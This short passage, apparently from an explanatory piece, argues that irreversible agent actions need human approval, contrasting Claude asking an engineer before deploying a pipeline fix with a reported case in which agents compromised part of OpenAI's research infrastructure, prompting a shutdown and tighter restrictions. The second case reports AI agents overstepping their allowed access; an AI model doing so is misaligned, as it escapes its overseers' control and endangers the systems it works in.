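Irreversible steps need approval even when the agent has done everything else well. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. At OpenAI, agents compromised part of the company's research infrastructure. When OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions.
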